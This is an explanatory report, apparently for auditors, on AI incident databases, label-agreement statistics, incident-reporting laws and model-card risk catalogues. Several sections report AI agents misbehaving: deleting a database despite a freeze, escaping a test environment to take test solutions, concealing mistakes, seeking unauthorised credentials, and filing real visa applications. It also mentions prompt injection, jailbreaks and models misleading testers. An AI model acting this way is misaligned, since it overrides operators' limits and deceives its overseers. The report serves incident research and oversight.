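The OECD's total is about ten times that of the AI Incident Database, but the two totals can't be used to compare amounts of harm because the OECD also counts hazards. One OECD entry from September 2026 is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, which the AI Incident Database would normally exclude because it describes no specific event. Late news coverage may also add duplicates to the OECD's total. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* concludes that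 the three collections' conflicting definitions and separate taxonomies make comparable research difficult. All three also rely on published accounts, so they can't count harms that went unreported.

### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

General databases may describe how an agent failed, but they do not require their editors to record it in a fixed form. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) presents a collection that does require this. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, and found 602 candidates, which became 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source that they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation supporting it.

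The required fields include the agent's role in the event, how independently it acted, what triggered the failure, and which safeguards were in place. If the source does not cover a field, the curator must enter "unknown". Kumar and colleagues code the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a task that a user had given it.

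Another field separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realised. Researchers also showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without anyone clicking on it. The registry counts this as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the 487 records, 184 involve realised harm. Among the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from researchers reporting a weakness to the vendor, only five do. The share of records with realised harm therefore depends largely on how many such reports the curators collect, and it is not a failure rate.

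The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that happened without an attacker, 87 of them with realised harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. An agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's database on its own. To test for that, an auditor would have to vary the agent's workload and permissions with no attacker present, and check whether it can recover from mistakes.

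Some required fields cannot be filled from the available sources. The sources contain no information on how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record. The curators disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first curator's labels, so Kumar and colleagues do not report how often two people would independently choose the same labels.

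### Testing the MIT tracker's labels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has tried to measure agreement of this kind for its AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, April 2025) described this approach. The tracker charts the results, including the number of incidents per year by risk domain and by severity. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have drawn on the tracker.

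For the pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents, using only the raw reports and the same instructions as the models. The team chose one incident from each of the seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common. The reviewers used five taxonomies. Three came from the MIT repository (the causal taxonomy, the domains and the subdomains). The other two were harm severity, rated separately for each of ten types of harm, and the EU AI Act risk level, the tier from minimal to unacceptable that would apply under the Act.

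The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each rating. The team compared eight language models against these labels.

### How quadratic weighted kappa works

For categories with no natural order, such as domains, the team used the percentage of exact matches. That measure is too crude for severity or risk level, because it treats a disagreement between "minimal" and "limited" risk in the same way as one between "minimal" and "unacceptable". For these ordered scales the team also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily and allows for agreement by chance:

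κ = 1 − (Σ d² × O) / (Σ d² × E)

Here d is the number of levels by which the two ratings of an incident differ, and O is the number of incidents with that difference. E is the number expected if each rater had given the same number of ratings at each level but assigned them to incidents at random. The sums run over all possible values of d.

Suppose two experts each sort the same ten incidents into four tiers. Each puts two in the lowest tier, five in the second, two in the third and one in the highest. They agree on six incidents, including the one in the highest tier, and differ by one tier on the other four.

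| Tiers apart (d) | d² | Observed (O) | Expected (E) | d² × O | d² × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 4 | 15.2 |

Kappa is 1 − 4/15.2, or 0.74. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

With only ten incidents, a single rating can change kappa considerably. If the second expert had rated the highest-tier incident two tiers lower, exact matches would have fallen only from six to five, but kappa would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.33.

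### What the pilot found

The two reviewers did not agree closely. Before their discussion, kappa was 0.31 for harm severity, usually interpreted as "fair" agreement, and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level, usually interpreted as "moderate". MIT attributes this to incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience, and taxonomies that require judgement. The EU scale may be especially awkward to apply because the law assigns risk levels to uses of AI, so a reviewer has to work out from a news story how the law would treat the system.

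Under the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the human baseline on harm severity, domain and cause. On subdomains, the models that fell below the baseline missed it by about one incident. The EU risk level was much harder to classify, and four of the eight models had a negative kappa: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Across all models and versions of the instructions, the errors showed no strong bias in either direction, with 43% too high and 57% too low.

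The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations, especially where their ratings differed from the agreed labels, and to suggest five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately, then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

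### Why this is thin support for trend charts

The human reviewers agreed so little that matching their baseline is a modest achievement. The comparison also favoured the models, because the baseline measures how well two reviewers agreed before discussing their labels, while each model's score measures its agreement with the labels they settled on afterwards. Discussion should have removed some of the reviewers' mistakes, so a model no better than either reviewer might still beat the baseline.

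The sample is also very small. Ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains. Even if the ten had been a random sample and a model had labelled them all correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

The result for the EU risk level is weaker still, because the team developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications using the models' errors on those incidents, and the team then chose the version that worked best on them. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other cases. The clarifications may also have suited Opus 4.6 better than the other models, because it wrote them.

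A trend chart also requires the errors to stay roughly the same from year to year. Suppose a model often mistakes security attacks on agents for ordinary malfunctions. As agents become more common, the chart would show a rise in malfunctions even if their true number had not changed. Ten incidents are far too few to rule this out.

MIT acknowledges several of these limits. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and says that there were few incidents and few reviewers. It also notes that language models can invent details or cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which explains the tracker's severity ratings, says that patterns in the data are only indicative and need further analysis. Citing a forthcoming article, it also says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The severity scale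 now has 13 types of harm, but the pilot covered only ten. It therefore offers no evidence on the three that MIT added for the tracker: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

MIT will next run a larger study of incidents, setting aside some that humans have reviewed to check how the tracker performs as the instructions change. Future versions might also score how relevant every category is to an incident instead of choosing one, which would help with cases like Replit's. MIT also plans to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions. That will change the figures for past years as well as new ones, so anyone who cites a trend from the tracker should record the date they took the data.

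## What incident databases miss and what reporting duties add

Even if the MIT tracker labelled every incident correctly, it would cover only those in the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes where other incidents are missed. Its co-authors include Slattery and Mylius, who work on the MIT datasets, and Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these collections.

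### Six filters between a harm and a database

An event enters a public database only if it passes six filters in turn:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: people recognise it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
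6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound from one filter to the next. In an invented example, self-driving cars cause 1,000 minor injuries a year and a lending algorithm causes 1,000 unfair refusals. An injury has a 90% chance of passing each filter it reaches, and a refusal has a 70% chance. After six filters, the database holds about 531 of the injuries, or 53% (0.9⁶), but only about 118 of the refusals, or 12% (0.7⁶). It would show more than four injuries for every refusal, although the two harms are equally common. A single filter can remove even more. If people recognise the algorithm's part in only 5% of the refusals, the database can hold at most 50 of them.

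Events are most likely to enter an incident database when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and when they affect English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online until the company has to comment. Bias that comes to light through a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being recorded, because somebody first has to trace the harm to an algorithm. Slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources are the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues' example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and nobody has identified the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model.

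The Replit and Toronto cases fit this account. Lemkin already had an audience among software businesses when the agent deleted his database, and Chaudhary was a lawyer whose office a suspicious client could telephone. Someone who paid the fraudsters and was too embarrassed to tell anyone would not appear in an incident database. An auditor who searches for incidents involving a lending model and finds none therefore learns very little about whether such models do harm.

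The events that do get recorded often have little detail. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. Since the editors began collecting these responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Press reports rarely explain a failure well enough for another developer to avoid it. Richards and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings.

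### Reading the annual counts

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, which implies 149 for that year. *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 for 2025. Both chapters use figures from the AI Incident Database, whose editors keep adding older events, so the totals for past years can still change.

The yearly incident count is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and what share of those harms is recorded. The count grew by a factor of 2.43 between 2023 and 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that use grew by 80% and the share recorded by 35%. That would account for all of the growth (1.8 × 1.35 = 2.43) with AI no more harmful per use than before. Many other combinations would give the same result, including some in which AI became much more dangerous,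 so the count alone can't show whether AI became more harmful.

The OECD's Monitor also shows a steep rise, to a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, but the two collections probably draw on many of the same news stories, which weakens the confirmation. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey avoided this problem by surveying organisations directly. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests a real increase at some organisations, though the answers depend on what they notice and are willing to admit.

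Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call the annual counts severe underestimates, which is very likely right. They also read the rise in counts as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the counts, which would also rise if journalists took more interest.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm in conversations where Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. To estimate the totals, they combined figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how many of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning (about 0.15%) and how often its models respond badly.

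| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's Monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses as a share of conversations | 60% | 33% |

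According to the estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by about two thirds because many more people used the product, even though the chance that a given conversation went badly fell by almost half. Anyone relying on the AI Incident Database would conclude that the problem had grown sixfold.

The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also apply failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones, which probably overstates the number of harmful responses. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 58.6% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% chance that both were growing. The remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't publish how often they try.

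### A count as a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Government officials they interviewed thought that even a lower bound would help with risk assessments. For an auditor, one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen and should be tested for.

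Treating a database count as a minimum requires more care for a narrow question than for AI as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm, which left three individual cases, so 77 would have been a very poor minimum for the number of such cases. Editors also record allegations, some of which may be false.

Minimum counts for two years also can't show whether incidents rose or fell. If at least 149 incidents occurred in 2023 and at least 362 in 2025, the true number could still have fallen, for example from 5,000 to 4,000. The software that Mengesha and colleagues wrote to search the databases is supposed to report no trend if it finds fewer than three matches in either year, and the AI Incident Database had only two matches for 2024.

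Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Its records contain 537 relevant incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Most involved property damage and some may be duplicates, but the 2025 figure is nearly three times the AI Incident Database's total for all kinds of AI that year.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

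AI developers have no equivalent duty to report everything that goes wrong inside their laboratories, and in 2026 the public learned of several serious events in other ways. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. The following week, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in while it was testing their hacking ability. The models had escaped the test environment and taken solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the activity internally.

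Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest incident dated from the previous October. OpenAI also announced a voluntary procedure for publishing straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will have longer. Its alignment research lead, Kai Chen, said that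 the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

Anthropic made further disclosures in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

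Without pressure to publish, companies might have kept some of these events secret, and others became public even though the company involved had not disclosed them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, lists independent researchers and government evaluators among the other sources of such news.

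The police in Philadelphia criticised the delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. So a legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay much, though better monitoring might have.

Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but an auditor could not cite it as evidence that OpenAI's controls were adequate.

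### Four sets of rules

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest reporting duties. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a class of highly capable models, must report to the EU's AI Office. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while the rules for high-risk systems take effect later. A voluntary Code of Practice gives model providers more detailed instructions, including deadlines.

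California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. The federal process is newer and less settled. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while advanced agents are being trained and evaluated.

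| | EU: general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | US federal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of advanced AI |
| Threshold | A "serious incident", such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | A "critical safety incident", such as injury, death or dangerous deception outside an evaluation | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks; the voluntary practices add loss of control and near misses |
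| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | "Immediately", with no fixed number of days |
| What becomes public | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | No publication rule; information goes to federal agencies |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary practices published; reporting process still in design in early November |

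The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these rules. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But an official of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

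The gap arose when the law was drafted. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* notes that hacking incidents became reportable only if they caused physical harm, whereas New York's bill, as it then stood, also covered potential harm. A narrow threshold spares officials many minor reports, but it also means they don't hear about serious failures that happen to injure nobody.

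Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual third-party audits, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

The federal practices address this kind of event. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not any outsider is harmed. Actions that an attacker mainly caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, don't count. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The Replit deletion would fit the wording too, since the agent ignored a freeze, but it happened in a commercial product, and the practices cover only training and evaluation.

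None of these rules would add much to the public databases. EU reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. An auditor working for a developer should therefore ask for copies of any reports the developer has filed and for its internal log of events it decided not to report.

### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI makes seven recommendations, several of which would widen one of the six filters. Two would extend the law's scope, one to near misses and the other to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change might have brought the Hugging Face breach within a law like California's. More reliable ways to identify which agent took an action would help with attribution, and rules on what data developers must preserve would help with recording.

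To encourage disclosure, GovAI suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements that give some protection to companies that report early and candidly. Companies might want this protection because, as Hoefer explains, a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. It is hard, though, to protect the report without also excusing the conduct, and a company that could escape liability by reporting promptly would have less reason to prevent the incident.

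GovAI also wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, so the company under investigation would no longer choose the scope. Developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they had made them and share the lessons across the industry. The seven recommendations do not include publishing the reports, so researchers outside the industry might still have to rely on the press.

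Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that laws like New York's RAISE Act cover too few models. The Act selects models by the money and computing power spent on training them, which Matias and Zhang consider a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. They would instead look at how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, many of them for finance and business.

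Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, pose a further difficulty because the original developer may never see what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, a reporting duty on the model's developer would probably produce no report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model.

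Matias and Zhang's case is persuasive for the incidents that ordinary people are most likely to meet. SB 53 would not have required anyone to report the Replit deletion or the Toronto fraud, which are on record only because somebody spoke up and journalists took an interest. The EU's rules for high-risk systems already cover deployers, which sets a precedent. Compliance would be expensive, though, since a small firm that builds on an open model may not have the staff to investigate a failure. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, common standards for incident reports, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that the evidence itself may be unreliable, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and there is no reliable way to minimise this yet.

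## Catalogues that tie risks to named models and datasets

Reporting duties and incident databases start from an event, and the people who record it often don't know which model was involved. An auditor who knows which model a product runs on needs evidence about that model. Its developer may have described some weaknesses when publishing it, and outsiders may have found others by testing or using it. Both sources are incomplete, because developers choose what to disclose and outsiders need somewhere to report what they find.

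### From 765,973 repositories to 2,863 risks

The AI Model Risk Catalog consists of developers' own statements. Rao and colleagues took a snapshot of Hugging Face in July 2024. Each model there has a repository, a folder for its files that may include a model card. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, and discarded any that were empty or copied.

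| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Model repositories | 765,973 |
| Model cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
| Cards with real content in that section | 9,668 |
| Cards whose risk text is unique | 2,672 |
| Risks extracted from those cards | 3,588 |
| Entries after manual review | 2,863 |

Of the 64,116 risk sections, 52,983 were unfilled templates, and some of the others just referred readers to another card. Only about 2% of all the cards had real content on risks.

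Those 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from card to card. When several cards had the same text, Rao and colleagues kept the one with the most downloads. Removing the duplicates makes the catalogue readable but also removes many links between risks and models. If a hundred cards share a paragraph, an auditor searching for one of the less popular models may find nothing, even though its card lists several risks. Searching for the base model as well is therefore worthwhile, and the card of the model under audit is worth reading in any case.

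### Extraction and classification by a language model

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to process 2,672 cards because reading them by hand would have taken too long. They instructed it to decide whether a section discussed risks, extract the exact sentences, and rewrite each risk as a verb and an object in at most 20 words. One example in the instructions was "Underperforms on non-English languages". They revised the instructions until the results matched human annotations, with 90% agreement on a sample of 50 cards.

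The short format makes entries easy to compare, but it leaves little room to describe the conditions under which a developer saw a problem. An auditor who wants to reproduce the problem should go back to the original card.

Software then removed near-duplicates, keeping the longer entry of each pair. It treated two entries as the same risk if they scored at least 75 on a measure of matching text and above 0.85 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. Because this worked only partly, one researcher went through the remaining entries by category and a second checked each removal. They took care to keep details about particular models and datasets, although they probably couldn't restore a detail that the software had already merged into a longer entry.

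GPT-4o also assigned each risk to one of the seven MIT domains and a subdomain. It did this three times, and Rao and colleagues kept a category only if it came up at least twice. This vote removes occasional errors but not consistent misreadings.

Rao and colleagues checked the labels in three ways:

- They labelled 50 risks by hand and found that GPT-4o agreed with them on 84%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.
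- They had GPT-4o label the entries in the MIT repository, which people had already coded. It chose the same domain for 83%.
- They reviewed the classification of every risk in the catalogue and judged fewer than 1% to be wrong.

Many of the mismatches in the second check involved overlapping domains. One entry in the MIT repository describes an ideal system that people use for a purpose its creators did not intend. GPT-4o put it under misuse, while the MIT coders had put it under AI system safety. Rao and colleagues reasonably argue that such cases aren't necessarily errors. But the repository's entries are often longer than the catalogue's phrases, so the 83% may not hold for the catalogue.

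The gap between 84% agreement and an error rate below 1% probably comes from how the two were measured. Someone labelling a risk from scratch may choose a different but equally defensible category, while a reviewer only has to find the existing label acceptable. The labels are good enough for finding entries, but not precise enough for an auditor to rely on small differences between category totals.

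### What developers write about their models

Developers write mostly about bias and poor performance. "Discrimination and toxicity" accounts for 44% of the catalogue and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" for 37%, nearly all of which concerns lack of capability or robustness. Overreliance on AI and socioeconomic harm each make up less than 2%. The pattern partly reflects what Hugging Face hosts, since 62% of the models are language models.

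Some entries are too vague to test. "Generates confusion" could apply to almost any model, and an auditor couldn't say what result would confirm or refute it. Other entries are specific enough to suggest a test. One developer warned of problems with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). An auditor can give that model texts of 100, 128, 150 and 300 tokens and see where its performance drops. If the company under audit uses the model to sort customer complaints, the auditor can also check how many complaints exceed the limit.

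Many entries are advice, such as a warning not to use a model in place of a professional legal adviser. Before running any tests, an auditor can compare this advice with how the company uses the model and report any use that the developer warned against.

The risks also vary with what a model takes in and produces. Models with inputs other than text account for 9% of all the risks, but for 22% of those on socioeconomic and environmental harm and 20% of those on privacy and security. Models that accept several types of input account for 14% of the entries on malicious use. It makes sense that a model that can process photographs or voices would raise more concerns about privacy and impersonation. But the numbers behind these percentages are small. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has fewer than 60 entries, so 22% is about a dozen at most, and a few developers who listed many risks could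 have produced the difference.

### The decline in completed risk sections

Rao and colleagues compared their snapshot with an earlier one from October 2022, which contained 32,111 cards. They report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%, and the average length of the unique sections from 883 to 760 characters.

The first of these declines is not certain, because the paper gives both 5,546 (17.3% of the total) and 4,546 (14.2%) as the number of cards with risk sections in 2022. The lower figure would leave almost no decline, but the higher one is probably correct, since the paper's percentages match it.

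The 14% for 2024 also includes all the unfilled templates. The share of cards whose risk section has real content fell much more steeply, from about 13% in 2022 to 2% in 2024. The number of such cards more than doubled, from 4,179 to 9,668, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of well-known ones and reuse the original risk section.

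The subjects of the entries also changed between the two snapshots. The share about malicious use rose fourfold and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold, possibly because more models now handle images and other media. Both shares were very small to begin with. Only about 1% of the 474 entries in the 2022 version, or roughly five, were about malicious use.

### Newer studies of model documentation

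The catalogue contains nothing that developers added or changed after July 2024, so an auditor in late 2026 needs more recent evidence on what model cards contain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the 500 models with the most downloads in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure.

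Popular cards are also more likely to discuss risks, although many still don't. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, was one of the 12 and describes misuse, out-of-scope uses, limitations and bias.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports worse results from a much larger sample of about 97,940 Hugging Face models. An AI bill of materials is a structured inventory of what went into a model. The researchers found technical limitations listed for 16.7% of the models, a safety risk assessment for 9.8% and a named dataset for 39%. These figures may be too low. They also found no stated intended use for any of the models, but cards like Stable Diffusion's do state one, so the study's software probably could not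 read some kinds of information.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 Hugging Face model cards, more than 90% of which described the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. The cards also often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests, but seldom discussed them in depth.

Even the developers of leading open-weight models omit important risk information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) covers ten of the most downloaded models released in 2025. The developers of six described how they had selected training data for safety, though the descriptions for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were only one to three sentences long. Developers generally didn't report whether safeguards would survive deliberate tampering, which is one of the main things an auditor of an open-weight model would want to know.

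These studies can't show whether documentation has improved since 2024, because they use different samples and different tests for what counts as a risk section. They all indicate that an auditor who opens a card at random will probably find little about risks, but has a better chance of finding more if the model is popular.

### Why a silent card is not evidence of safety

A card may omit a risk because the developer tested for it and found nothing, because nobody tested for it, or because the developer chose not to disclose it. How much an auditor can infer from the omission depends on how often developers report flaws that exist.

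Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of models of some kind have a particular flaw, and that developers mention it on 5% of the affected models' cards and on none of the others. A model whose card doesn't mention the flaw still has a 39% chance of having it. If developers mentioned the flaw on 80% of the affected models' cards, that chance would fall to 12%. Only 2% of cards had real content in 2024, so the first case is much closer to the truth.

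In March 2022, somebody showed on Twitter that a widely used sentiment classifier, a model that decides whether a text is positive or negative, classified the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country named. The developers later documented the bias in the model card. Until then, the card had not mentioned it, although a few minutes of testing could reveal it.

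When a card omits a risk, an auditor can infer more from the omission if the developer lists every test and its result, including the tests the model passed. Without such a list, the auditor should record that the card gives no information on the risk, and test for it if a failure could hurt the product's users.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The sentiment classifier also has an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American nonprofit. AVID belongs to the second kind of evidence, reports by testers and users. Unlike the AI Incident Database, it records reproducible details down to particular models and datasets, and it accepts reports of flaws that have harmed nobody.

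Its records come in two classes. A vulnerability is a recurring way in which AI systems fail, while a report documents one occurrence with evidence. In AVID's *Database*, the editors divide reports into four types, with progressively stronger quantitative evidence:

- An issue is a judgement based on one example or a handful.
- An advisory is a judgement based on several incidents.
- A measurement has data and a metric behind it.
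- A detection is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or fails a statistical test.

An auditor can judge from the type how much work remains. An issue shows that a failure is possible, but the auditor still has to find out how often it happens.

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AVID's taxonomy has two views of the same risks. The "effect" view, for auditors, sorts failures into security, ethics and performance. The "lifecycle" view, for developers, sorts them by the stage of work at which they arise, from understanding the business problem to deployment. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the report on the sentiment classifier. The report is labelled ethics, bias and deployment. It names the exact model and gives the test sentence, so an auditor could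 repeat the test in an afternoon with a list of countries.

The database was very small for years. It started with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports, and Krawczyk and colleagues could find only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its website. In 2026 its editors rebuilt it and added 277 reports. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that new entries cover only general-purpose AI, including models, agents and the software developers use to build them. The editors have paused adding vulnerabilities because the field has no agreed definition of one. Users can now apply several taxonomies, including AVID's own, so a security team and a policy team can sort the same evidence differently.

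AVID's size is still a poor measure of how well it covers particular models. The first 58 reports with a 2026 number are all advisories, mostly about ordinary security weaknesses in software such as PyTorch and LangChain, which developers use to build AI systems. These matter to an auditor of a product that uses the software, but they aren't about how a model behaves. The next 66 describe jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and similar attacks. Most of their titles refer only to "multiple models", so the auditor has to open those reports to see which models they cover.

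The dozens of reports that follow all cover one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each describes a single test by Garak, a program that sends a model large numbers of known attacks. There are so many reports mainly because somebody scanned the model thoroughly, but a person who counted reports by model might conclude that Kimi K2 is unusually dangerous. The titles show only that a test took place, so the auditor has to read the results to learn whether the model failed.

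### MITRE's AI Risk Database

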